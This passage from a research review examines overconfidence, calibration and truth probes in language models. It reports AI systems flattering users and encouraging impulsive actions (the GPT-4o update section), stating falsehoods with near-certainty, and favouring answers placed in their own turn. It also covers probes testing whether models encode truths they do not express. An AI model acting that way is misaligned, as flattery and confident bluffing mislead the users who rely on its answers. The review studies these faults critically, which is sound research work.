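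Some of these errors are about well-known subjects. Qwen3 8B placed the Battle of Waterloo in France, with a confidence of 0.989, and gave Saskatoon rather than Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. Mistral 7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*. Most of the confident errors on PopQA were about less familiar subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

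### How well the claim holds up

An answer can have a mean token probability of 0.95 even when the model gives the whole answer a lower probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.86, 1 and 1, the geometric mean is 0.951, but the whole answer has a probability of only 86%. A five-token answer can pass with a probability as low as 77%. So even a perfectly calibrated model could be wrong on more than 5% of the answers that pass. This can't explain the rise, since the same rule applied to both versions, but "near-certain" is a slight exaggeration.

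The accuracy results are harder to explain. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair in the main results, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it rose in all of theirs. Strict matching may have counted some of the chat models' correct answers as wrong because they were phrased unusually. It can't account for many of the confident errors, because two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed that 98.6% were false. The paper also contradicts itself, because an appendix that separates the two sets of questions shows Mistral 7B's accuracy rising from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The main results give the base model an accuracy of 52.3%, which can't be an average of 28.5% and 45.1% because it is higher than both.

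The ratios are inconsistent too. Qwen3 8B has a ratio of 35.4 in the main results but 10.0 in a later test on the same questions, where its confident errors rise from 92 to 924. Mistral 7B's ratio goes from 14.1 to 25.9. Confident errors rise about tenfold or more in every version of the figures, so that finding seems reliable, but the ratio for any particular model doesn't.

That later test examined the chat format:

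| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

In Huang and colleagues' tests, removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, 85% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. These counts don't support their conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The weights do matter, since without that format the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. This comparison is imperfect, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples, while the post-trained models without the chat format got only the question.

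### Where in the network confidence appears

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the probabilities. Huang and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout step to earlier layers, to see which token would score highest at each layer. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the scores of the two leading tokens were nearly equal up to layer 26. Within three more layers the gap exceeded 4 points. A 4-point gap makes the leading token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up.

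They infer that overconfidence arises in the late layers. However, they selected only answers that ended above 0.95, so the gap had to open somewhere, and it opened in much the same way for right and wrong answers in both the base and the post-trained model. The finding therefore shows where the model settles on a token, which isn't necessarily where post-training caused the overconfidence. According to an appendix, the two models already differ in the middle layers. At layer 16, the post-trained model's distribution over tokens was less spread out than the base model's by 2.7 standard deviations. The logit lens can also miss information that a layer holds in another form, and trained probes do find signs of correctness in the middle layers.

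The lens gives some idea of whether the model had the right answer available. For Mistral's confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked sixth among all possible tokens, so the right answer was often a close competitor. On PopQA, whose questions are more obscure, it typically ranked 42nd, so the model had probably never learned the answer and was confident about a guess.

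Asking the model again rarely corrects these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question, Mistral repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. Much of this repetition follows from how they chose the errors, since an answer with a probability of 95% will appear in all ten samples about 60% of the time. Still, a developer can't detect these errors by checking whether a model contradicts itself.

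### Confidence after each training stage

The developers of Tulu 3 published a checkpoint after every stage of training, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues tested all four.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident correct answers, share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
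| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After verifiable rewards | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no ratings, quadrupled the number of confident errors. DPO then more than doubled that number, and training with verifiable rewards added another 37%. The last increase is perhaps the most surprising, because verifiable rewards depend on correctness, but the checks didn't cover trivia, so caution on trivia questions earned no reward.

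The pattern is less regular in Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, which made 186 confident errors as a base model, 13 after fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to longer answers. The fine-tuned model wrote sentences of about ten tokens rather than bare names, and ordinary variation in wording lowers the mean probability. With the threshold at 0.80, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). They also point out that the model became steadily more certain of its first token. However, the first token of a full sentence may be just "The", and certainty about that has little to do with whether the model is certain of the fact.

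Comparisons between checkpoints can't show that a training objective caused a change, because the stages also differ in their data. Tulu 3's fine-tuning used about 940,000 examples, and its DPO stage used different prompts and answers. If the preference data contained more short, assertive replies, training on them might have raised the model's confidence under any objective.

Huang and colleagues' own training runs come closer to separating the two. They used DPO to train Mistral 7B Instruct, which already made 1,615 confident errors. One pass through 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, raised the count only to 1,630, while the same number of pairs from HH-RLHF raised it to 1,718. The effect of DPO therefore depended heavily on the preference dataset, and was negligible with UltraFeedback.

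They also varied β, using the UltraFeedback pairs. The trained model made 1,595 confident errors at β = 0.2, 1,630 at 0.1, and 1,701 at 0.05. The reweighting formula predicts the direction of this change, since a smaller β exaggerates any preference in the data. The differences between these counts are tiny compared with the increases from base to post-trained models. Those larger increases come either from much longer training or mostly from something other than the preference objective.

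### A limit on what DPO can learn from one pair

For each pair of answers, DPO increases a margin, m, which is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the rejected answer's. An answer's implied reward is β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. This loss keeps falling however large m gets, so every further pass through the data pushes m up a little more.

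Most datasets record a single verdict for each pair of answers, so DPO treats a narrow preference as if it were unanimous. If enough raters judged each pair and 73% preferred one answer, the verdicts of the other 27% would partly offset the rest, and the margin between the two answers would settle at a fixed value.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to cap the margin, replacing the loss with

−log σ(min(m, M)), where M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log V)

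H is the entropy of the starting model's prediction for the first token, which is higher when the model is less certain, and log V is its maximum for a vocabulary of V tokens. Once m exceeds M, the pair has no further effect on training. If the starting model is certain, M is 3.8, which corresponds to a 98% chance that a rater would choose the preferred answer. At half the maximum entropy, M falls to 2.3, which corresponds to a 91% chance.

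The variable cap is meant to make a model learn less from a preference about something it doesn't know, but in practice the cap hardly varies. Mistral 7B Instruct's first-token entropy averaged about 0.9 on the test questions, out of a possible 10.4, which gives a cap of about 3.5. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, the model made 153 confident errors after standard DPO, 142 with a fixed cap and 138 with the best variable cap, compared with 140 before this training.

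The full experiment ran for ten passes through the preference data:

| Passes | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Reduction | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

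The advertised reduction of up to 35.3% comes from the eighth pass, when standard DPO had made the model far worse than it was at the start. Compared with the starting model's 1,615 confident errors, the capped version had removed only 3.5%. The cap protects a model from too much preference training, and it didn't lower scores on three reasoning benchmarks, but it doesn't undo overconfidence from earlier post-training. Calibration error also rose during the capped run, from 0.279 to 0.363, though less than under standard DPO. The cap made essentially no difference with Qwen3 8B, whose margins didn't grow out of control under standard DPO.

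### Probability and wording

Most users never see token probabilities, so they judge a chatbot's confidence from its wording or ask how sure it is. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish token probabilities from stated confidence, such as "I am 80% sure", and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer.

These signals can diverge because they measure different things. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and gives "Mark Twain" a probability of 60% and "Samuel Clemens" 35%. Both names are correct, but neither probability is very high. A model may also have learned to phrase every answer the same way, which raises its token probabilities whether or not it has learned the facts. A stated percentage is just more text. The model has learned from people's writing and from post-training which numbers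 tend to follow an answer, and nothing in the usual training forces those numbers to match its probabilities.

In one test, Huang and colleagues instructed models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. Qwen3 8B then avoided 75% of the errors to which it had given a token probability of at least 0.95, but it also lost 35% of its correct answers in the same probability range. The same instruction eliminated only 8% of such errors for Mistral 7B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model may therefore abstain when instructed, even from answers to which it gives high token probability, but how readily it does so varies widely between models.

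As for which measure is better calibrated, Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence stated by models trained with RLHF was often more accurate than their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' newer results point the other way. For each MMLU question, they presented the four options one at a time and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. These are averages over their six pairs of models, with the option probabilities from the first experiment for comparison:

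| Measure of confidence | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the option is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated as a percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Post-training worsened calibration on every measure, and stated percentages were the worst calibrated throughout. But this test is harsh on stated confidence because only one option in four is correct, so a model that answered "86%" every time would get a calibration error of 0.61. The post-trained models were in effect rating almost every option they were shown as likely to be correct, which is a serious fault. Stated confidence may well be more useful when a chatbot is asked about an answer it chose itself, which is closer to what Tian and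 colleagues tested.

### More confidence in "its own" answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Post-trained models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for the probability they gave to "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for confidence expressed in words. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest differences on the last two measures, at 1.5 and 2.5 points.

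This result is surprising because a sycophantic model might be expected to favour the user's answer. The user in these prompts only supplies an answer and doesn't claim to believe it, which may matter. The models didn't write the answers in the assistant's turn either. The researchers put each of the four options there, including three wrong ones, so the answer's position in the conversation raised the models' confidence.

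Someone who wants a better-calibrated confidence estimate can move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for one. This reduced the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. Part of that gain is almost automatic, because anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its calibration. The test doesn't establish that models judge answers more carefully when they seem to come from someone else.

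### Wrong answers from current products

Nobody outside the companies can repeat these experiments on the leading commercial models, because their base versions aren't public. The companies rarely publish calibration results either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outsiders can still measure how often the products answer wrongly when they could have declined.

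Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy across all questions than GPT-5 thinking mini. But when GPT-5 thinking mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If a correct answer earns 1 point, o4-mini would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.04 points. Few people who look up facts would accept so small a penalty. The comparison shows that a model can abstain far more with almost no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't identify what OpenAI changed in training to achieve this.

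Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 economically important topics, from law and medicine to software. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. The testing company that runs the benchmark also calculates a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right.

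On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since their net scores are below Fable's, they can't have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. A user might reasonably prefer Fable, which gives more correct answers, or Gemini, which gives wrong answers much less often, on under 4% of all questions. The hallucination rate means little without the accuracy. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, but a tiny model like this can achieve such a rate by declining most questions.

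The figures have improved quickly. In an earlier edition of the rankings, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the best net score was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with an accuracy of 67%, which implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong, twice Fable 5.2's figure. The newer version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger. A model can know more than others without being better at admitting what it doesn't know. The original Fable 5 had also come first for factual recall, but according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, it ranked only 15th at avoiding hallucination.

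Benchmark questions are deliberately hard, so errors are rarer in ordinary use. Aigazine reported figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, for prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access found that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 1.5% and 8.8%, slightly worse than the original GPT-5's 1.1% and 7.3%. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also describes hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

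These improvements show that post-training does not inevitably make a model bluff. But they are little evidence of good calibration at high confidence, because a model that declines to answer more often may still be just as confident in its remaining errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a reward change making a deployed product worse involved flattery more than factual error. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published two explanations. According to the fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

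The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest addition can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the main reward but 1 point higher on users' ratings. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the flattering answer still scores 0.08 points lower overall. If they make up 20%, it scores 0.04 points higher. At β = 0.1, the first mixture cuts the odds of a flattering answer by more than half, and the second raises them by about half.

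Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. User trials have the same weakness as the first ratings in the shopping experiment, because they measure whether people are pleased, and this model's fault was that it aimed to please them.

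The episode resembles Williams and colleagues' simulations of training on user feedback, but it involved real users. It is still weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than it may appear, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and introduced newer training data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It didn't publish a version of the model trained without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

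## Looking for truth inside the model

A chatbot that gives a confident wrong answer may lack better information, or it may have that information but not use it in the answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers use probes to test whether the model's internal activations carry information about truth, and they alter the activations to test whether the model's answers depend on that information.

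### How to train and test a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train probes in the usual way. One of their datasets contains 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They run each statement through a language model and record the activations at the final full stop, because the activations there can draw on every earlier word. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers at that point. Let h be the list of numbers from one layer, and let μ be the average of these lists over the training statements. The probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as

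P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where σ is the logistic function and w is a list of 4,096 weights. Training adjusts the weights so that true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities, while the language model stays as it is. The finished list of weights is the truth direction for that layer.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of 1 and 2, and the probe's weights were 1 and 0.5. A statement with activations of 3 and 1 is 2 above the first average and 1 below the second. Its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which the probe converts to an 82% chance of being true. A common shortcut is to skip the fitting and calculate the direction by subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones.

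Poulis and colleagues fit each probe on 70% of the statements and test it on the rest. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher.

A probe with thousands of weights can score well on held-out statements by exploiting any regularity they share with the training statements, so researchers also test it on a different kind of statement. As further checks on the authorship probes, Laubrock refitted them with shuffled labels, which lowered the AUC to 0.50, and compared them with classifiers that only counted words.

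### How steering tests for use

Steering tests whether the model uses what a probe detects. Researchers add a multiple of the truth direction to the activations while the model generates an answer. If the answer depends on this direction, shifting the activations for a false statement towards the true side should make the model more likely to call it true. Researchers usually report the change in log-odds, where an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of an answer.

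Any large enough push will disturb a model, so a fair test also includes pushes of the same length in other directions. Laubrock used 100 other directions, half of them random and half the differences between randomly chosen groups of statements. Even a clear effect can be misleading late in the network, where the activations already contain the model's answer, "true" or "false". Pushing them towards "true" changes that answer however the model reached it.

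### Truth or something that goes with it

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found truth directions without labels. They gave a model each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then looked for a direction that assigned the two versions one high and one low probability, adding up to about 1. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) instead trained a small neural network on labelled statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) reported that a single direction separated true from false statements and carried over to new topics and sentence structures. They could also make a model treat false statements as true by altering its activations.

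Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a probe may detect something merely correlated with truth. They showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated statements. A classifier that has learned to associate "Paris" with "France" will do well on "Paris is in France" and badly on "Paris is not in France".

Poulis and colleagues found that this failure depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements, but its AUC on negated ones was close to 0. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both. So the objection holds for the early layers, where negation reverses the meaning of the probe's direction, but it doesn't rule out a more general representation of truth in later layers.

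Probes are also less reliable on harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which require counting as well as knowing where the cities are. A probe trained on statements of this kind reached an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on these longer lists. Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the directions they found were almost perpendicular to those they had found without the question.

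Most of these experiments use short statements written by researchers, whereas chatbot users are concerned about errors in text the model wrote. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic datasets, including one from models' own answers. They only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and found that generalising to the model-generated text remained difficult.

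### Do models know more than they express?

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of a fact as the proportion of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. They say the model has hidden knowledge if a probe ranks answers better than every score based on the output.

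One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
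| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The probe ranks both correct answers first, although it gives neither of them even a 50% chance of being correct.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. No person or company in the probe's training questions reappeared in the test. On average, the probe's score for knowledge was 40% higher than the best output score. For example, if the output ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a gap of that size would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3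 32B, a larger model, it was 12.5%.

On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This limits what developers can gain from such probes, because choosing among the model's answers can't recover one it didn't produce. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

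Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2025) had already reported that a model can encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. They probed the model's activations at the words in its answer that state the fact. Gekhman and colleagues' three main models had all been through post-training, so without a comparison with base models, we can't attribute the gap between what the models encode and what they write to ratings.

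In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the answer is mostly no. They took 50 labelled questions and subtracted the average activations for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. They then used the resulting direction to choose answers on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with 12 models of 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. On the three knowledge benchmarks, this method was less accurate than the models' own choice of a letter in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. With 200 labelled questions, the gap was still 8.2 to 12.8 points.

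The two results conflict less than they seem, because they use different baselines. When Armstrong and colleagues compared their direction with the probability of the answer's own text, the direction did better in 34 of the 36 combinations. That probability also depends on wording. In the Volvo example, a model may be unlikely to write "Volvo Buses" for reasons unrelated to who made the bus. Having the model choose a letter removes this problem and lets it compare the options. Much of what looks hidden when a model writes freely may therefore be available if we ask in a better way.

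The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. The direction was more accurate than the lettered answer in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A direction computed from the answer text alone, without the question, kept 96% of this accuracy. It also worked on separate true and false statements, so a quirk of the benchmark's wording is less likely to explain the result. The advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5 14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match this internal information. Hidden knowledge seems most plausible when a small model has to choose between the truth and a familiar falsehood.

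Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a model that scored no better than chance because of a badly placed threshold. They asked Qwen3 0.6B 1,200 yes-or-no questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The correct answer was yes for half of them, but the model always answered yes because its output score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no". The size of that difference still separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for an internal probe. Raising the threshold for "yes" above zero, by an amount estimated from other questions, increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

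A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues reported, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A successful probe in such studies may therefore be detecting what wrong answers look like.

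Probes may also detect the model's confidence, which is visible in its output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict how badly a model would predict the next token. In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's estimate and the model's loss was 0.51, but it fell to 0.29 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activations. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation, with a range of 44% to 76%. This shows why researchers need to compare a probe with the model's output before concluding that the model is hiding something. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to truth directions, though, because these probes predicted errors in next-token prediction and not the truth of statements.

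What remained after these controls had some practical value. On question-answering tests, a probe that flagged 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring the output probabilities missed. The gain is modest, since flagging answers at random would also catch some of these errors.

A model's activations are a better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states in words. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes that read activations consistently beat stated confidence in all three subject areas tested. The probes were better calibrated after the model had worked out its answer than before. Part of their advantage over stated confidence comes from being trained on labelled examples.

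### Truth directions and sycophancy

If post-training teaches a model to agree with users, it might also change how the model represents the truth of what it says. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical truths, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others.

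Ying and colleagues also collected sycophantic answers. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. Sometimes the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert. They paired each of these cases with one where the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

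Probes trained on the ordinary statements scored about 0.55 on these pairs, hardly better than guessing. The questions may be partly responsible. Many science problems need several steps of reasoning, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes do badly on such tasks. But a probe trained on all the kinds of data performed well on each of them, including the sycophantic answers. So at least one direction works for all of them, though training on the ordinary statements alone doesn't find it.

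Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions in models work for every kind of statement they tested, some for several kinds, and some for only one. They found the narrow ones by removing the general directions from the activations and then training new probes on what was left.

Their work also shows that the angle between two directions can be misleading. Activations vary a lot along some dimensions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights on the dimensions that hardly vary make little difference to its scores. Suppose one probe has weights of 1 and 3 and another has weights of 1 and −3. Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. If the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, weighting by variance changes the similarity to 0.83, and the probes will mostly agree. This weighted measure explained 98% of the variation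 in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Nearly perpendicular directions, such as those Armstrong and colleagues found for TruthfulQA and the other benchmarks, may therefore have more in common than they appear to.

Post-training made the models represent sycophantic answers less like other statements. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The questions were of the same kind for both versions, so their difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when Ying and colleagues kept the probes' weights smaller.

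They suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. It might, but the only evidence is that the two changes occur together. The comparison also combines every stage of post-training, so it can't show whether preference ratings caused the change.

### Answers repaired and answers made worse

These are Laubrock's results for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with the sensitivity scores converted to AUC:

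| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.00 | 1.00 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | not released | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | not released | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | not released | 1.00 |

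(The Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" little probability, so their figures are less reliable.)

Before post-training, a probe could perfectly separate true negations from false ones in Apertus, but the model's answer score ranked the true ones lower. Changing the threshold could not fix this. A probe trained on affirmative statements also ranked negations backwards in the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, with AUCs of 0.16 and 0.18. These models' answers appear to have depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way had AUCs of 0.98 in Apertus and 0.69 in OLMo 2.

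To find where the improvement came from, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model while both processed the same prompt, a method called activation patching. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the statement at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, this never produced more than 23%, but copying the activations for the words after the statement produced 96% by layer 10. Fine-tuning therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement, but in Apertus it mostly changed how the model used the statement to form an answer.

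Post-training changed little on statements about a wider range of facts, probably because the base model's answers were already nearly as good as the probe's. In OLMo 2, the base model's answers had an AUC of 0.90 and the probe's had 0.94, so the answers were limited mostly by what the model had learned.

When models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text, by contrast, post-training made their answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons on the same prompt. For example, Gemma 3 12B's AUC on textbook summaries fell from 0.88 to 0.68, and Qwen3 8B's on newspaper articles fell from 0.40 to 0.24. Different wordings of the prompt changed individual results considerably, so the decline is better established for the average than for any one model. In the two models Laubrock examined this way, copying the text's activations at layer 16 made no difference, but copying the activations at the words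 after the text transferred the decline. Saying that the models "represent" authorship somewhat overstates the evidence, however, because classifiers that simply counted words separated the texts as well as the probes did.

The fine-tuning data may explain why one judgment improved and the other didn't. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and Laubrock's search found no requests to judge authorship. The training experiment with labelled news texts supports this explanation. Laubrock fitted a probe to detect the authorship of news in the base model, then applied it to chat messages, which it tended to rank backwards. After training on correctly labelled news, the model's answers about the chats correlated at 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. A couple of thousand examples had made the answers depend on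 information that the base model already represented, even where that information was misleading.

Post-training also made the models' judgments more extreme. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of answering "AI" should differ by 2.77 between these two conditions. Base models shifted by 6 to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 130 to 390%. This fits the pattern in released models, where post-training exaggerates confidence.

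### Does the model represent approval?

A model trained for approval might develop an internal estimate of how much approval an answer will get. Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in models of 70 million to 2 billion parameters. In one experiment, they rewarded three models for continuing film reviews with positive words, using scores that people had given to each word. Probes for these scores usually recovered the sign of a score but not its size. In one model, "great" had a true score of 3.1 and an estimate of 1.0, while "precious" had a true score of 2.7 and an estimate of −0.81. The correlation between estimated and true scores was at most 0.09.

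Other experiments used DPO to train models to prefer either helpful and harmless answers or toxic ones. Probes were then at least 99.8% accurate at distinguishing texts this training would favour from texts it would penalise. But the texts differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and a model can represent those qualities without any training on ratings. The probes were about equally accurate whether training had rewarded harmless or toxic text, so they may have detected the content of the texts rather than whether training favoured them.

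Marks and colleagues also removed features that GPT-4 had linked to the film-review task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and didn't change in the third. So the outputs depended slightly on features related to sentiment, but this doesn't show that the models estimated their reward.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found stronger signs that models estimate reward internally, though the reward in their study was for a correct answer. Using fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, they could predict whether the model would solve a problem before it began to write. These early predictions were only moderately accurate, but accuracy improved by the end of the answer.

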